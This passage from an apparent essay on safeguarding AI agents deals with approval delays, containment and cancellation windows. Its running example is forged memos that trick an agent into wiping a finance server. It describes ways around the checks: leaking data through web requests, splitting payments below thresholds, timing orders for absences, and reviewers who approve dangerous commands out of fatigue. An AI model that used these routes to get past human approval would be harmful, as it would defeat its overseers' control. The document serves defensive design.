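The strongest reply to the danger of real emergencies is that the agent can immediately contain the problem with reversible measures, while destruction, disclosure and payment wait. In the Friday example, the transfers will supposedly run from a single server. Disconnecting that server would stop them as surely as wiping it, and would also preserve the evidence, so the agent would have no reason to wipe it within the hour even if the memos were entirely true.

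Suppose containment reduces the harm of waiting in a real emergency from $50,000 to $5,000. With the other figures as before, the delay now pays if more than about 1.4% of urgent claims are false, down from 12.5%. Containment also has a cost when the claim is false, because the server is offline for no reason. If that outage costs $20,000 and one claim in five is false, the average cost is $4,000 per claim, far less than the $70,000 of loss prevented.

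Limiting immediate action to containment also avoids the mistake of Beanstalk's emergency procedure, which allowed any action. An attacker can still cause an outage, but the company can limit it by letting the agent disconnect only one machine at a time and by alerting someone whenever it does.

Some systems delay the containment of an attack. Elastic, a software company, illustrates its approval step with an order to isolate a computer after a security alert. If nobody responds within 24 hours, the step fails, and in this example the computer stays connected. Caution can be justified, since disconnecting a hospital's server could harm patients. But if nobody is watching during a real attack, the delay gives the intruder at least a day.

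The company can also contain the agent. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends graduated steps, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and shutting it down. An order to wipe a finance server on a Friday evening suggests something is wrong with the server or the agent. The hold service could pause all of the agent's outside messages until someone has investigated.

Containment works best against demands for destruction, because disconnecting or locking something usually removes the immediate danger. A snapshot can even make the destruction reversible if the agent can't reach the copy. Payments are harder to contain. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal to hold an agent's service fees in escrow until someone has verified the work. Escrow suits the purchase of a report, but a hospital that demands a deposit before surgery may not accept money it can't yet use.

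Containment helps least when people outside the company need a warning. If an agent reads about a gas leak next to a school, no reversible measure inside the company replaces a call to the fire brigade. The company could exempt one action from the delay, a call to the emergency services with a fixed message and no attached files. A forger could exploit this to send a fire engine to the school on a false alarm, but not to obtain the payroll. The report to the regulator in the Friday example doesn't need an exemption, because it can wait until Monday once the server is offline.

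### Orders timed for an absence

An attacker can often learn when nobody will be watching. Automatic replies show when staff are on holiday, and an agent that answers email may tell him when the office reopens. If orders lapse unless someone approves them during the delay, he loses most of this advantage.

If an action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, the window can be set to count only the time when someone is on duty, as the UK rule for bank payments counts only business days. A 24-hour window opened at 6 p.m. on Friday would pause until 9 a.m. on Monday and end at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The company also has to enter public holidays, or an attacker could time the action for a holiday, when no one is there to cancel it.

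It could also pay someone to be on call. If this cuts the mean notice time from eight hours to one, and checking still takes four, an eight-hour window gives a canceller enough time in 98% of cases (1 − *e*^(−4)). That is a higher share than with a 24-hour window and a mean notice time of eight hours, and genuine orders wait a third as long. But the person on call must also be able to check the story at night, when the finance director may not answer the phone. AWS recommends planning in advance whom to alert if the main reviewer doesn't respond.

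### Cancellers who believe the story

The people who receive the alert can also be deceived, and common advice on approvals may make this more likely. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning and data sources, since they can't judge a proposed action without them. In the Friday example, an alert that followed this advice would show the reviewer the forged memos, along with a summary by an agent that treats them as genuine.

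The hold service can reduce this risk by showing the requested action and the bank's list of scheduled transfers before it shows the agent's case. Auth0 limits the message in its requests to 64 characters, which is too short to explain a decision but also leaves a forger little room to be persuasive.

Adding a second approver helps only if the two reach their conclusions separately. If each has a 30% chance of believing the memos and they judge independently, the chance that both believe them is 9%. If they read the same memos and discuss them by phone, that chance may be close to 30%. In the design above, one approver could check the bank's records while the other calls the finance director, each before reading the memos.

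A forger may also want an order cancelled. If the agent has disconnected a server because of a real theft, a fake message from the bank saying that nothing is wrong could persuade someone with cancellation rights to reconnect it. Reconnecting the server early should therefore require the same checks as approving the wipe.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many requests stop reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This high rate is not alarming in itself, since most of the requests are presumably harmless. But Anthropic had a research firm show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each while they worked, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

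The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic uses the results to argue for replacing these requests with an automatic check. A manager deciding about her own company's server would probably do better, but if she recognised only 13.6% of false orders, *c* would be about 0.125 even with a 24-hour window on a weekday. In the first cost example, the delay would then prevent $12,500 of loss per urgent claim and cause $40,000 of harm.

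Asking reviewers for approval less often reduces their workload but leaves more actions uncovered. Waghmare and Sufi applied several sets of approval rules to recordings of earlier tests with agents. In 1,209 harmless tasks, the most protective rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. An agent that completed 100 such tasks a day would send its reviewers about 157 requests. Restricting approval to the most severe actions reduced the total number of requests from 1,904 to 1,087. But in the recordings of successful attacks, these narrower rules held the harmful action in only 9 of 29 cases, while the most protective rules held it in all 29.

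Executing orders by default reduces reviewers' work because they don't have to answer harmless ones. The company can list routine deletions in a daily summary and reserve phone alerts for orders to wipe servers, send files outside the company or pay new recipients. AWS also allows reviewers to approve a recurring operation once, as long as the approval is limited to a specific command or resource. If an approval covered every deletion, a forger could use it to avoid the window.

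People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that a single request covering the whole response to the supposed theft would get more scrutiny than twenty requests to approve individual commands. It doesn't show that users spot dangerous plans, since some of those who reject a plan probably just want a different one.

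### Harm through actions that don't wait

An agent can disclose data without sending an email. If it requests a web page whose address contains the company's bank details, the owner of the website receives them, although the agent appears only to have read a page. A delay window that covers only outgoing email would not delay this request.

Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rules are designed to cover such combinations. Once the agent has read any data, every tool that could send data out requires approval, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. These rules held the harmful action in 29 attacks, including 11 that a simpler rule that lets all reading through would have missed. Catching all 11 depended on treating web requests as a possible leak. The added protection required only nine more approval requests over the 1,209 harmless tasks. The recordings all come from one older model,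 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the attacks were not designed to evade these rules, so a determined attacker might find other gaps.

A large payment can similarly avoid the delay if the agent splits it into many small ones, each below the amount that triggers a delay. MetaMask, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, limits the total that can leave its wallet for agents in any 24 hours. Transactions that its threat scan flags also wait until the owner approves them by phone or email. A limit on the total doesn't prevent smaller thefts, but the company knows in advance how much it could lose in a day.

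Changes to records need protection too. IT Brew describes an agent for a cleaning company that decided whether each completed job form updated an existing record or added a new one. A wrong decision could have overwritten a good record and affected what people were paid. The consultant who set it up added a second agent that first collects new records in a temporary folder.

The agent can also pass the story on to colleagues, since its messages go out immediately. An employee who reads on Friday evening that thieves are emptying the pension fund may try to wipe the server himself. If the delay applied only to the agent's account, his order would take effect at once. The hold service therefore has to be the only way for anyone, employee or agent, to wipe the server.
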